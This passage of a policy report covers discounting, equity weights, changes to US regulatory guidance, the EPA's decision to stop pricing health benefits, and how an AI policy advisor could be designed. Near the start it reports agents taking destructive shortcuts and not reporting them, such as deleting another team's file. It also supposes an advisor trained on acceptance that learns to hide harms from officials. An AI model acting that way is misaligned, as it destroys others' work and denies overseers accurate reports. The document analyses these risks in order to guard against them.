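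Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the failures. An agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Like the vase, the other team's work mattered to the people involved, but the instruction did not mention it.

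The large differences between models suggest that giving an agent an incomplete task does not inevitably lead to such behaviour. But even if each analysis had only a 0.8% chance of containing a shortcut, an agency that ran 100 independent analyses would have about a 55% chance of at least one. Gray Swan's scenarios test agents that carry out tasks, so the rates for policy analysis could be higher or lower.

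### Is an advisor that only recommends exposed?

An advisor cannot move money itself. It affects the river only if officials accept its advice, and they can reject a plan that sacrifices everything else to reduce one contaminant. Their review protects against omissions they notice in a plan they have time to read.

It protects less well when the advisor has already narrowed the choice. Suppose the advisor considers every way of dividing the $100 million in steps of $1 million, and shows an official the five with the highest scores. Their contaminant spending runs from $96 million to $100 million. The official picks the one that is best for the public, which leaves $4 million for everything else and produces welfare of 5.95, compared with 7.38 under the existing budget. The public ends up worse off because the advisor dropped all the good options before the official saw them.

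It would help to set a floor on other spending. If officials first required at least $40 million for everything else, the five options would spend between $56 million and $60 million on the contaminant, and the best would produce welfare of 7.81, almost the maximum. The floor can be approximate, and nobody has to put a price on the river. Showing officials the existing budget beside the five options, as British analysts do with "business as usual", would also have revealed the problem, if the comparison included the unmeasured effects.

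Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users, who are free to ignore its recommendations. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the objective includes. Each recommendation has a small effect, but users follow enough of them for the system to reshape what they see. A policy advisor that many departments consult every day could have a similar influence without making any decisions.

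Training can add to the problem. If developers reward an advisor when officials accept its recommendations, acceptance becomes the proxy, and a full account of the unpriced harms may lower its reward. The advisor could then learn to leave out information officials need to catch its mistakes.

For most policies, officials have time to notice a problem and change course. If the river deteriorates under this year's budget, they can move money back next year. But revising the objective works only while the loss is reversible, so it can't bring back the spring in the flooded valley. Before ranking the options, an advisor therefore needs to flag any that would destroy something irreplaceable, so that officials can decide whether to keep them on the list.

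## Surveys: what experts and the public would choose

The arguments so far do not determine the rate of pure time preference or the elasticity of marginal utility, but a government has to use some number for each, and it could ask people what they would choose. Researchers have surveyed economists, philosophers, civil servants and the public on these questions. The experts agree more closely on the discount rate than on the reasons for it.

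### Economists and philosophers on discounting

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and three colleagues, surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. It asked what risk-free discount rate a government should use for effects at least a century away. The median answer was 2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters would accept 2%, and about nine in ten would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

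The experts agreed much less about pure time preference (δ). The most common answer was 0%, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. At those rates, welfare a century away keeps 100%, 61% or 33% of its weight, so "the typical economist's view" depends heavily on which of the three is used. Freeman and Groom add that the experts did not seem to base their own recommendations on the Ramsey rule.

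The same team then put similar questions to a smaller group of philosophers, in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). The philosophers' median for pure time preference was zero. When they had to choose δ and the elasticity (μ) together for a climate model, the median pair was 0.075% and 1.25. Putting that pair and the economists' medians into the Ramsey rule shows how the two groups can agree on a rate:

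| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Discount rate if growth is 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Discount rate if growth is 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Equity weight at half the reference income | 2 | 2.4 |

The agreement depends on growth staying near 1.7%, and it does not extend to equity weights.

Mixing the two groups' answers can produce a rate that neither would choose. The UK reviewers' δ of 0.5% is the economists' median, and their elasticity of 1.25 matches the philosophers'. At the reviewers' growth forecast of 1.5%, the economists' numbers give a rate of 2.0% and the philosophers' give 1.95%, but the mixture gives 2.375%. The reviewers had other reasons for choosing 1.25, and their disaster adjustment lowered the rate. Still, the philosophers chose 1.25 alongside a δ close to zero, so their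 answer only weakly supports using it with a δ of 0.5%.

### The 2026 UK survey

Freeman and Groom opened an online survey in January 2026 as part of their review. They advertised it on social media and through professional societies, emailed contacts at British universities, and invited a group of academic experts. The Treasury sent it to government departments. Anyone could respond, so the results describe the people who chose to answer, between 77 and 109 of them on these questions:

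| Share answering yes | Everyone | Invited experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base the rate on social welfare, not market returns | 68% | 43% | 70% |
| The old values of δ, μ and growth are still right | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| The rate should vary with the time horizon | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| The risk premium should vary by project | 55% | 92% | 25% |

There were only 12 to 14 invited experts and 12 to 20 officials, but the two groups differed widely on risk. Nearly all the experts wanted a premium for each project's own risk, while half of the officials, whose departments would have to estimate that premium, opposed it.

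Respondents' median rate for a risk-free project was 2% over 10 years and 1.5% over 100. For a medium-risk project, the medians were 3% and 2.4%.

Two-thirds of respondents thought the old parameter values were wrong, yet their median answers for δ and μ were the old values, 0.5% and 1. Part of the explanation is growth, for which the median forecast over the next 10 years was 1.35%, well below the old value of 2%. The survey's introduction also told respondents the existing values, which may have drawn answers towards them. One respondent defended 0.5% because it was the median in the 2018 survey, so the two surveys are not fully independent evidence. A civil servant would have left μ at 1 while calling it "a finger in the air following a lot of economic dancing", and the median counts that answer the same as any other answer of 1.

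The question did not specify a direction, so the 80% who wanted the rate to vary with time did not all want it to fall. Most of the written explanations favoured a decline, but one respondent wanted the rate to rise. Some of those who favoured a decline cited uncertainty about growth, and others thought that nobody should discount the welfare of future generations. If economists became certain about future growth, only the first group would lose its reason for a declining rate.

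### Peer reviewers of the 2023 Circular

The White House invited eight peer reviewers to comment on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. They included Viscusi and Blomquist, whose objections to equity weights were discussed earlier, and the economist Joseph Cordes, who later published his comments. All three wanted agencies to show who gains and loses without making a weighted total the main result.

Their reasons differed. Viscusi doubted that the weights had public or professional support. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objected mainly that a weighted total mixes efficiency with fairness, so readers cannot tell whether a rule passes because it is efficient or because it is fair. Publishing the unweighted result first would answer much of Cordes's objection but would not address Viscusi's.

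Cordes also pointed out that agencies would first have to find out who ultimately pays. A factory owner may pay to cut emissions, then recover the money through lower wages or higher prices. Agencies would need new skills to trace this, and without more guidance they might each do it differently.

The draft proposed a discount rate of 1.7%, based on government bond yields. Cordes thought this figure was falsely precise, given the uncertainties in choosing a rate. He also thought it might be too low, because central banks had deliberately held interest rates down during the period used for the estimate. He preferred a default of 3%, with a low value of 2% and a high one of 4% or 5%. The final version used 2%. Cordes advised showing a range, while Freeman and Groom, who also accept that the true rate is uncertain, advised dropping sensitivity tests.

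Cordes and Viscusi both wanted separate figures for effects abroad. Cordes suggested asking how much Americans would pay for benefits to foreigners, which he expected to be less than a dollar per dollar of benefit. The rule in the earlier climate example had a net cost of $50 million to Americans and brought $450 million of benefits to people abroad. It would pass if Americans valued each dollar of those benefits at more than about 11 cents.

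### What the public prefers

People are far more impatient with their own money than any government is with public money. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) summarises 43 studies of private time preference, whose average estimates have a median discount rate of 35% a year. At that rate, the drinking-water rule's 30 years of benefits would be worth about $114 million today, against a cost of $600 million.

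Freeman and Groom reject such figures because the experiments mostly cover small personal payments over days or months. Preferring £10 today to £12 next month doesn't show how someone thinks a government should treat people born in 2080. When researchers ask people to choose on behalf of society, they often find a pure time preference near 1% or lower. But the reviewers also cite a similar 2026 study that found about 4%. Welfare a century away keeps 37% of its weight at a 1% rate but only 2% at 4%, so these studies do not yet provide a usable number.

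The evidence on inequality is more consistent, at least in its direction. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used gambles over life satisfaction, some about the participant's own life and some about society. It found that 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. It also found that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. The two aversions would be equally strong if people judged a society by imagining that they could turn out to be anyone in it.

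These preferences were unrelated to participants' politics, which weakens Viscusi's claim that the public does not agree about weights. But people who agree that inequality is bad can still disagree about how large the weights should be.

The study also measured a preference for helping people with low welfare, which equity weights leave out. A simple sum of welfare counts raising one person's life satisfaction from 4 to 5 the same as raising another's from 8 to 9. The equity-weight formula adjusts only for how much welfare people get from money. Someone who would rather help the first person wants an additional weight on low welfare itself, so the 87% cannot be converted into a value for μ.

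Economists have several ways to estimate μ from what people do. One assumes that a country designs its income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. The elasticity is then

μ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate)

A flat tax implies an elasticity of 1. A taxpayer with a marginal rate of 30% and an average rate of 21% implies about 1.5. Real tax systems also reflect lobbying, tax avoidance and worries about work incentives, so the method shows what a political process produced, not exactly what voters wanted. Freeman and Groom collect the British estimates alongside the experts' answers:

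| Source | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Economists, 2018 | median 1, mean 1.35 |
| Philosophers, 2023 | 1.25 |
| How life satisfaction rises with income | 1.32 |
| Invited experts, 2026 | median 1.4 |
| Income tax schedule | 1.52 |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.58 |
| Purchases of insurance | 2.19 |

### Using the range of answers

A survey can sometimes be enough to make a decision even if it doesn't establish the right value of a parameter. The drinking-water rule, for example, passes at any discount rate below about 5.2%, which includes every rate between 1% and 3% and all of Cordes's range, so officials could approve it without deciding which expert is right.

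The elasticity matters in the version of the rule where the people protected have half the median income and would pay $5 million per statistical life. At a 7% discount rate, that version breaks even at an elasticity of 1.27, which is in the middle of the table. At 3%, it breaks even at about 0.61, below every estimate in the table. So the dispute over elasticity affects this decision only if officials use a discount rate that few of the surveyed experts would accept.

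When the range of responses does not settle the decision, collecting more may not help. The UK reviewers combined welfare theory with market returns and showed that the best weights depend on how large the errors in each usually are. These errors can't be measured because nobody observes the true social discount rate.

Expertise also doesn't give anyone the right to choose. Freeman and Groom write that experts "provide evidence and argument rather than political authority", and they quote Dasgupta that "social ethics contains an irremediably democratic element". A public vote would have more authority over equity weights than over pure time preference, because equity weights mostly affect people who can take part, while the people who lose most from a high rate of time preference have not been born.

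### What an AI advisor loses by using the median

The median is attractive for an AI policy advisor because it is simple and one extreme answer hardly changes it. But an advisor that stores only "2%" has no basis for deciding when to change the number. If forecast growth falls, someone who derived 2% from the Ramsey rule would lower it, while someone who took it from bond yields would change it only if yields changed.

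Taking the median of each parameter separately can also misrepresent the group. Suppose three experts advise on a flood barrier that costs £20 million and prevents £200 million of damage in 100 years:

| | δ | μ | Growth | Discount rate | Benefit today | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0% | 1 | 1% | 1% | £74 million | Yes |
| Expert B | 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | £4 million | No |
| Expert C | 2% | 1 | 2% | 4% | £4 million | No |
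| Median of each parameter | 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | £28 million | Yes |

Two of the three experts would reject the barrier, but an advisor using the median parameters would recommend it. Using the median of the experts' final rates, 4%, would avoid this conflict with the majority but discard the reasons behind those rates.

A median also ignores how widely opinions are spread, which matters a great deal over long periods. Weitzman showed this in *Gamma Discounting* (2001), using the opinions of 2,160 economists. As *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains, his rate starts at the average opinion and falls faster the more the economists disagree:

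rate in year t = m ÷ (1 + t × s² ÷ m)

Here m is the average opinion and s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With his rounded figures of 4% for m and 3% for s, the rate falls to 2.4% in year 30 and 1.2% in year 100. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is then worth about $123,000 today, compared with $52,000 at the economists' median rate of 3%.

Averaging like this gives patient people most of the influence over how the distant future is valued. If one person in ten wants a discount rate of 0% and the other nine want 5%, that one person accounts for about 94% of the average value placed on a benefit in 100 years. This may be reasonable if the group is unsure about a fact, such as future growth, but if they disagree about ethics, averaging amounts to a voting rule that lets a small minority win.

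Other rules divide influence within the group differently. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes proposals by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, one of which is to take the most pessimistic view in the group. This rule would judge each policy by the rate that makes it look worst, using the highest rate for the flood barrier but the lowest for a power station that leaves later generations an expensive clean-up.

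*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues against choosing any single discount rate. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss from being wrong. Rejecting the drinking-water rule would forgo $296 million if 2% is right, while adopting it would lose $104 million if 7% is right, so the method favours adoption. But if one more respondent insists on 15%, the possible loss from adoption rises to $337 million and the recommendation reverses. Using the median response protects against one extreme answer having this much influence.

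An advisor can avoid most of these problems by keeping each respondent's answers together, running the analysis once for each set, and reporting which assumptions change the result. Officials would still have to choose one set when they need a single ranking of many policies. For the flood barrier, the report would show that B rejects it only because future people will be richer, while half of C's discount rate comes from giving less weight to later welfare. If forecast growth fell to 1%, B's rate would drop to 2% and B would support the barrier, but C's rate would drop only to 3% and C would still reject it.

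## Case records: how US rules changed between administrations

US governments have had to choose a discount rate without waiting for experts to agree, and they have changed it four times. According to Cordes, the Office of Management and Budget first told agencies to use 10%, then lowered the rate to 7% in 1992. Here is how the drinking-water rule would have fared under each set of instructions:

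| White House guidance | Discount rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | 10% | −$223 million |
| From 1992 | 7% | −$104 million |
| 2003 Circular A-4 | 3% and 7% | $184 million and −$104 million |
| 2023 Circular A-4 | 2% | $296 million |
| 2003 Circular A-4, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | $184 million and −$104 million |

In January 2025 an agency could have reported that the rule passed the cost-benefit test. By March it would have had to report that the result depended on the discount rate, even though there was no new evidence about the water.

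### Circular A-4 from 2003 to 2025

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses two discount rates because a rule can displace either private investment or consumption. The 7% rate approximates the return on private investment, and the 3% rate approximates what savers earned on government bonds in the decades before 2003. Agencies report results at both rates. For rules that affect later generations, they may add a calculation at a lower rate.

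For the 2023 version, officials repeated the bond calculation with newer, lower yields. They also dropped the 7% rate and accounted for displaced investment separately by counting each dollar taken from investment as more than a dollar of cost. If each dollar of the water rule's $600 million cost counted as $1.20, the total would be $720 million, and at a 2% rate the benefits would still exceed it by $176 million. Using a 7% rate to account for displaced investment reduces the value of every later death the rule prevents, which is a much cruder correction.

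The 2023 version also let agencies use discount rates that declined slowly over the very long run, apply equity weights, and, in some cases, count effects on people abroad. Cordes warned that the shape of a declining schedule depends heavily on assumptions about uncertain future rates, and that the draft gave little justification for the one it proposed.

Agencies had little time to use the new version. It covered proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and most final rules only from 1 January 2025, as Febrizio and colleagues report. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 text. The office did so in February.

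The same order gave agencies a second objective. For every new rule, they must identify ten to repeal, and the total cost of a year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, must be well below zero. This limit ignores benefits. An agency that wanted to adopt the water rule could offset its $600 million cost by repealing another rule that costs $700 million and brings $900 million in benefits. The agency would meet the limit, but the repeal would leave the public $200 million worse off.

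The most plausible legal objection to restoring the old Circular is procedural. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000 requires the budget office to issue guidelines on measuring costs and benefits and to have outside experts review them. The 2023 version went through public comment and review by eight experts, while the 2025 order replaced it without either. The government can reply that the 2003 text had its own review when it was issued. An opponent would also struggle to bring the case, because executive orders of this kind state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. The more promising route is to challenge a particular rule and argue that the agency acted arbitrarily by relying on interest rates from before 2003.

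### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. It became an official number because of a lawsuit. In 2006 the Department of Transportation set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without putting a dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent, arguing that estimates of the damage varied too widely. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that this was arbitrary, because the value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then set up an interagency working group, which published its first full set of values in 2010.

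These are the main official values for a ton emitted in 2020, in dollars of 2018 or 2020:

| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, from 2017 | United States | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, from 2017 | United States | 7% | $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 (EPA) | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |

A rule that cut emissions by 10 million tons a year at a cost of $300 million would have failed under both Trump values and passed under all the others.

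In *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the first two rows and attributed the sevenfold difference to counting only domestic damage. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% also divided the value by about seven. Scope and discounting therefore contributed about equally, in proportional terms, to the fall from $50 to $1. Scope accounts for $43 of the $49 drop because the table applies that change first.

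The rise from $51 to $190 came from both a lower discount rate and new research. Kevin Rennert and colleagues separated the two effects in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (2022), using a model that later contributed to the EPA's estimate. They estimated $80 a ton at a 3% discount rate and $185 at 2%. New evidence about the climate, the economy and the damage from warming therefore multiplied the value by about 1.6, and the lower discount rate multiplied it by about another 2.3.

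Scope accounts for a factor of about 7 in the gap between $1 and $190, discounting for a factor of about 16, and new evidence for a factor of 1.6. Most of the gap therefore came from decisions about whom to count and how much weight to give the future.

The 2003 Circular tells agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to use discount rates of 7% as well as 3%. The first Trump administration followed that text more closely than its predecessor had, so it would be unfair to treat the lowest figures as a simple abuse of the method. Courts have not settled whether agencies should count worldwide damage or only domestic damage. In 2016 an appeals court accepted a worldwide value in a case about commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of limits on methane from wells on public land, partly because the agency had counted only domestic damage.

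In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May the White House told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. This went further than the 2017 change. A reader who thinks that $1 a ton should be $50 can multiply the climate benefits by 50 and see whether the rule passes. If the agency sets no price, the reader can do this calculation only if the agency still publishes the emissions in tons.

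### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA similarly announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing two of the most harmful air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they measure less than 2.5 micrometres across, get deep into the lungs and raise the risk of early death. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, also damages the lungs. The EPA (2026) made the announcement in its economic impact analysis for a rule on new gas turbines, and said it would report emissions in tons until it had enough confidence in its models.

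The agency's stated reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected in particular to single estimates and to a shortcut that values every ton of pollution at a national average. It also questioned whether analysts should count health gains in places that already meet the national air quality standards, where it considers the evidence weaker.

The complaint about averages has some merit. If a ton of nitrogen oxides, which form both ozone and fine particles, does $40,000 of harm upwind of a city and $2,000 in a desert, an average of $21,000 is wrong in both places. That is a reason to model the harm locally or report a wide range, but the EPA did neither.

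#### How the analysis treats its other numbers

The EPA did not apply the same caution to costs. The turbine rule tightens the limits for some turbines and relaxes them for a few large, efficient ones. The EPA estimates that the tighter limits will cost $19.4 million and the relaxed ones will save $53 million to $106 million, both at a 3% discount rate. The savings estimate assumes one gas price and one level of use, so its range reflects only the assumed number of these large turbines, two to four in every five years.

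For the efficient turbines, the EPA also uses mismatched periods, counting fuel savings over 30 years but reporting the additional nitrogen oxides only up to 2032. A reader comparing the dollar savings with the tons of nitrogen oxides would therefore see all of the savings but only part of the added pollution.

The agency could have used break-even analysis, which requires no estimate of the harm. At the lower end of its range, the efficient turbines built in a single year save $10.4 million over their lifetime, after their higher purchase price, and emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year than less efficient turbines would. Spread over 30 years at 3%, the saving is about $532,000 a year:

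break-even harm = $532,000 ÷ 47 tons ≈ $11,300 per ton

At 7% the figure is about $8,800. Leaving aside the carbon dioxide saved by burning less gas, relaxing the limit is worthwhile only if a ton of nitrogen oxides does less harm than that. Officials who asked whether it does might answer "probably" or "nobody knows", but they would know what they were deciding. The EPA had values per ton for answering this kind of question, but it abandoned them.

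#### Uncertain does not mean zero

In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply to the EPA's reasons one by one. Hubbell used to lead the agency's work on valuing cleaner air, so he is partly defending his own methods, but much of the reply is easy to check. The EPA has published confidence intervals and sensitivity tests for decades, and its software produces a full range of estimates for both the number of deaths and their value. The agency had also surveyed experts on how far to trust the link between particles and mortality, and used the results in dozens of analyses.

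Hubbell and Krupnick argue that a national air quality standard is a policy decision about acceptable risk, and that harm continues in areas where the air is cleaner than the standard requires. Reviews have repeatedly found that deaths rise in proportion to fine particle concentrations, with no safe threshold, and some recent studies find a steeper rise at low concentrations. The evidence is thinner at those concentrations, as the EPA acknowledged in 2024. That is a reason to use a wider range of estimates, but it does not make zero the best estimate.

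They also point out that the 2003 Circular, which this administration restored, tells agencies to report the full probability distribution of benefits and to include side effects. The EPA therefore departed from its own government's guidance.

#### What the missing numbers would change

Leaving these benefits out of the dollar totals can turn a rule's net gain into a net loss, as the tighter national limit on fine particles that the EPA adopted in 2024 shows. Hubbell and Krupnick quote the agency's estimate that the limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, or as much as $77 for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, which the 2026 practice would show as a net loss, with the benefits described in words.

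The sums for the turbine rule are smaller. The Biden administration's 2024 proposal would have brought health benefits worth up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. Because the proposal called for tighter limits than the rule the EPA adopted, this figure measures what the public may have lost through the weaker rule, not the health benefits the EPA left uncounted for the adopted rule.

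Pricing health does not always favour the stricter option. In February 2026 the EPA repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, the agency had estimated in 2024 that those limits would bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, at a cost of $860 million. The priced benefits covered only half the cost, so defenders of the limits would have had to argue that the unpriced benefits were worth at least $430 million. The administration could have defended the repeal with the old method.

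#### Later rules and the courts

EPA took the same approach beyond the turbine analysis. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email telling staff to use that analysis's wording in all new clean-air rules. The summary tables of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), an October analysis of oil and gas wells, list economic gains in dollars and the increase in emissions separately, in tons.

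Two larger repeals followed the same pattern in public. In February the EPA ended greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) notes in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that the EPA's own analysis includes costs of repeal that exceed the savings. In September the agency repealed key carbon standards for power plants and claimed about $310 billion in savings (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a November 2026 Resources for the Future estimate that Hubbell co-wrote, puts the harm from the additional air pollution at about $780 billion for power plants and light-duty vehicles, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

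Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The environmental groups call the refusal to quantify health benefits unlawful and arbitrary, and the 2007 ruling on carbon suggests that their argument is serious. The case still appears to be pending.

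In June 2026, a unanimous panel of the same court refused the EPA's request to throw out the 2024 limit on fine particles, as Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The EPA had argued, among other things, that the previous administration failed to consider the cost to businesses. The ruling keeps the limit in place for now, but it does not decide whether the agency may stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of meeting it.

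The administration does not appear to have published a draft of a new Circular A-4. Hubbell and Krupnick expect other agencies to adopt the EPA's arguments, and they expect those arguments to help open the way for major changes to the circular. For now, the practice of the EPA, one of the largest regulators, contradicts the written guidance.

### Should tax and transfer rules be exempt?

Even when everyone follows the White House guidance, the standard analysis leaves out the main effect of some rules. Suppose the Treasury interprets a tax law in a way that lets business owners keep an extra $5 billion a year and saves $100 million in paperwork. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations*, by Nou, Weisbach and Daniel Hemel, explains that the guidance seems to treat tax revenue as a transfer, neither a cost nor a benefit. The analysis would then show a net benefit of $100 million and leave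 out the $5 billion.

In April 2018 the government began to require cost-benefit analyses for many more tax rules. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations has failed. What should come next?* (2020) concluded that the results were of little use in judging the merits of the rules and often failed to identify giveaways in them. In June 2023 an agreement between the Treasury and the budget office exempted tax rules from White House review, but the second Trump administration restored the review in 2025. In the November 2026 article that Speck excerpts, Leiserson and Bryant extend the criticism to benefit programmes and ask the White House to exempt both. They still want agencies to do economic analysis, which they argue can help officials judge whether a rule's compliance costs are worth paying, but only if it includes the transfers that are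 the reason for the rule.

Lienke (2023) observes that the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes and benefits does not apply to rules that run the benefit programmes themselves. For example, an agency deciding who qualifies for food aid is already making a decision about redistribution.

Equity weights offer another solution. If the business owners have twice the median income and taxpayers with the median income make up the lost revenue, the 2023 Circular's weights turn the $100 million gain into a loss of about $3 billion. But the result then depends almost entirely on the weights. In *Cost Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations*, Leiserson (2018) already thought that any new framework would raise "deeply political questions", and that analysts could be transparent but probably couldn't reach an apolitical verdict. He wanted them to report revenue, tax avoidance, compliance costs and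 who gains or loses.

Exempting tax rules from White House review also has a drawback, because the review does more than check net benefit. Susan Dudley, who ran the review office under George W. Bush, argued that it gives draft rules "a dispassionate and analytical second opinion" and makes agencies consult each other, according to the Tax Policy Center's *OMB Review Of Tax Regulations*. Her argument supports reviewing tax rules but doesn't require judging them by a number that omits their purpose. The White House could keep the review and replace the net benefit with Leiserson's list. An AI advisor could work the same way if its designers let it report who gains and who pays without also requiring a score.

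### When the guidance changes under an AI advisor

The official objective for an AI policy advisor that started work in 2024 would have changed within a year. The EPA proposed the turbine rule in December 2024, when the 2023 Circular applied to new proposals, and finalized it in January 2026 under the 2003 version. The advisor's designers could have it follow whatever guidance is in force, follow the guidance and flag departures from it, or keep its own standard.

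The argument for following the guidance is that elected officials are entitled to choose the weights. Much of the change in the social cost of carbon came from decisions about how much to count harm to foreigners and future generations, which climate research could not settle. Voters can remove a president whose weights they dislike, but not an AI advisor that keeps using a 2% discount rate and worldwide damage because its developers preferred them or because it learned them from documents written in 2023. Cordes similarly argues that human analysts would do best to leave weighting to decision makers and the political process.

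That argument applies to changes in how much an effect counts, but much less to a decision to stop estimating the effect. If a government openly valued a prevented death at $1 million, voters could see that choice and punish it. They have nothing to dispute when a government reports tons of pollution without estimating the deaths it causes. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* notes that the public can also use these analyses to hold the government accountable.

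A practical way to test an analysis is to ask whether a reader who rejects the government's weights could redo the calculation with different ones. If the agency publishes yearly costs and benefits, a reader can replace the 7% discount rate with the earlier 2%. A reader who objects to counting only domestic effects can add the foreign ones if the agency reports them separately, as the 2003 Circular requires. The turbine analysis fails the test because a reader would first have to model how the pollution spreads and whom it reaches.

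The test will not settle every case, because someone must decide when evidence is too weak to support an estimate, and an administration may sincerely require stronger evidence than its predecessor did. An advisor can still check whether an agency applies the same standard to costs and benefits. If the agency rejects a health estimate as too uncertain but accepts an estimate of 30 years of fuel savings based on one assumed gas price, the advisor can report the inconsistency without taking a position on either number.

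To follow the guidance, the advisor also needs to know which rules take precedence. An official at the EPA might tell the advisor to leave out health benefits that should be included under the Circular. If the advisor simply obeyed, it would help the official evade the government's own rules. It would be better to instruct the advisor to put statutes first, then executive orders and the Circular, and then agency practice, and to point out any conflict between them. The advisor could still produce the official's version, but state what it omits and how large the omitted effect would have to be to change the result.

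The advisor should flag only departures that could reverse a decision or change the ranking of options, because flags lose their value when there are hundreds of them. Flags also do little good if only the officials who ordered the departure see them. Publishing them with the rule would let courts and voters use them.

A fixed standard is also useful, because nobody can compare rules from 2016, 2019 and 2024 if each used a different value for carbon. An advisor could run every analysis a second time with the same reference values and show the result beside the official one. Congress or its auditors could choose the reference values, so that the values would have some authority beyond the developer's preferences. The official result would still take precedence, and a change in the gap between the two results would show when a government had changed its weights.

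## Observational studies: whether the numbers are accurate and used

At a 3% discount rate, the drinking-water rule's benefits exceed its $600 million cost by $184 million. That margin would disappear if the treatment equipment cost 31% more than the agency expected, whichever version of Circular A-4 was in force. Researchers have compared old forecasts with what happened to find out how common such errors are.

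### What regulations cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared official forecasts for 28 regulations with later studies of the same rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, 14 or more of the 17 errors would be overestimates less than 1% of the time.

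Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) had published more detail on 25 rules in a discussion paper with the same title. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own error range, or within 25% of its estimate:

| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
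| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

At the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, estimates of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than expected. Some firms did not comply, and sometimes there was less pollution to remove than the agency had thought. Suppose a rule is expected to remove 100 tons at $1,000 a ton, and each ton removed is worth $2,000. If it removes only 50 tons, its cost is $50,000 lower than forecast, but its net benefit is also $50,000 lower, so looking only at the cost would make the rule seem more successful than it was.

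In other cases people found cheaper ways to comply. Officials expected one limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers changed their practices and destroyed three. Cost forecasts were also too high for seven of the eight rules that relied on economic incentives, such as pollution permits that firms can trade. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends giving firms flexibility in how they comply, a point the EPA made when it reappraised its mercury rule.

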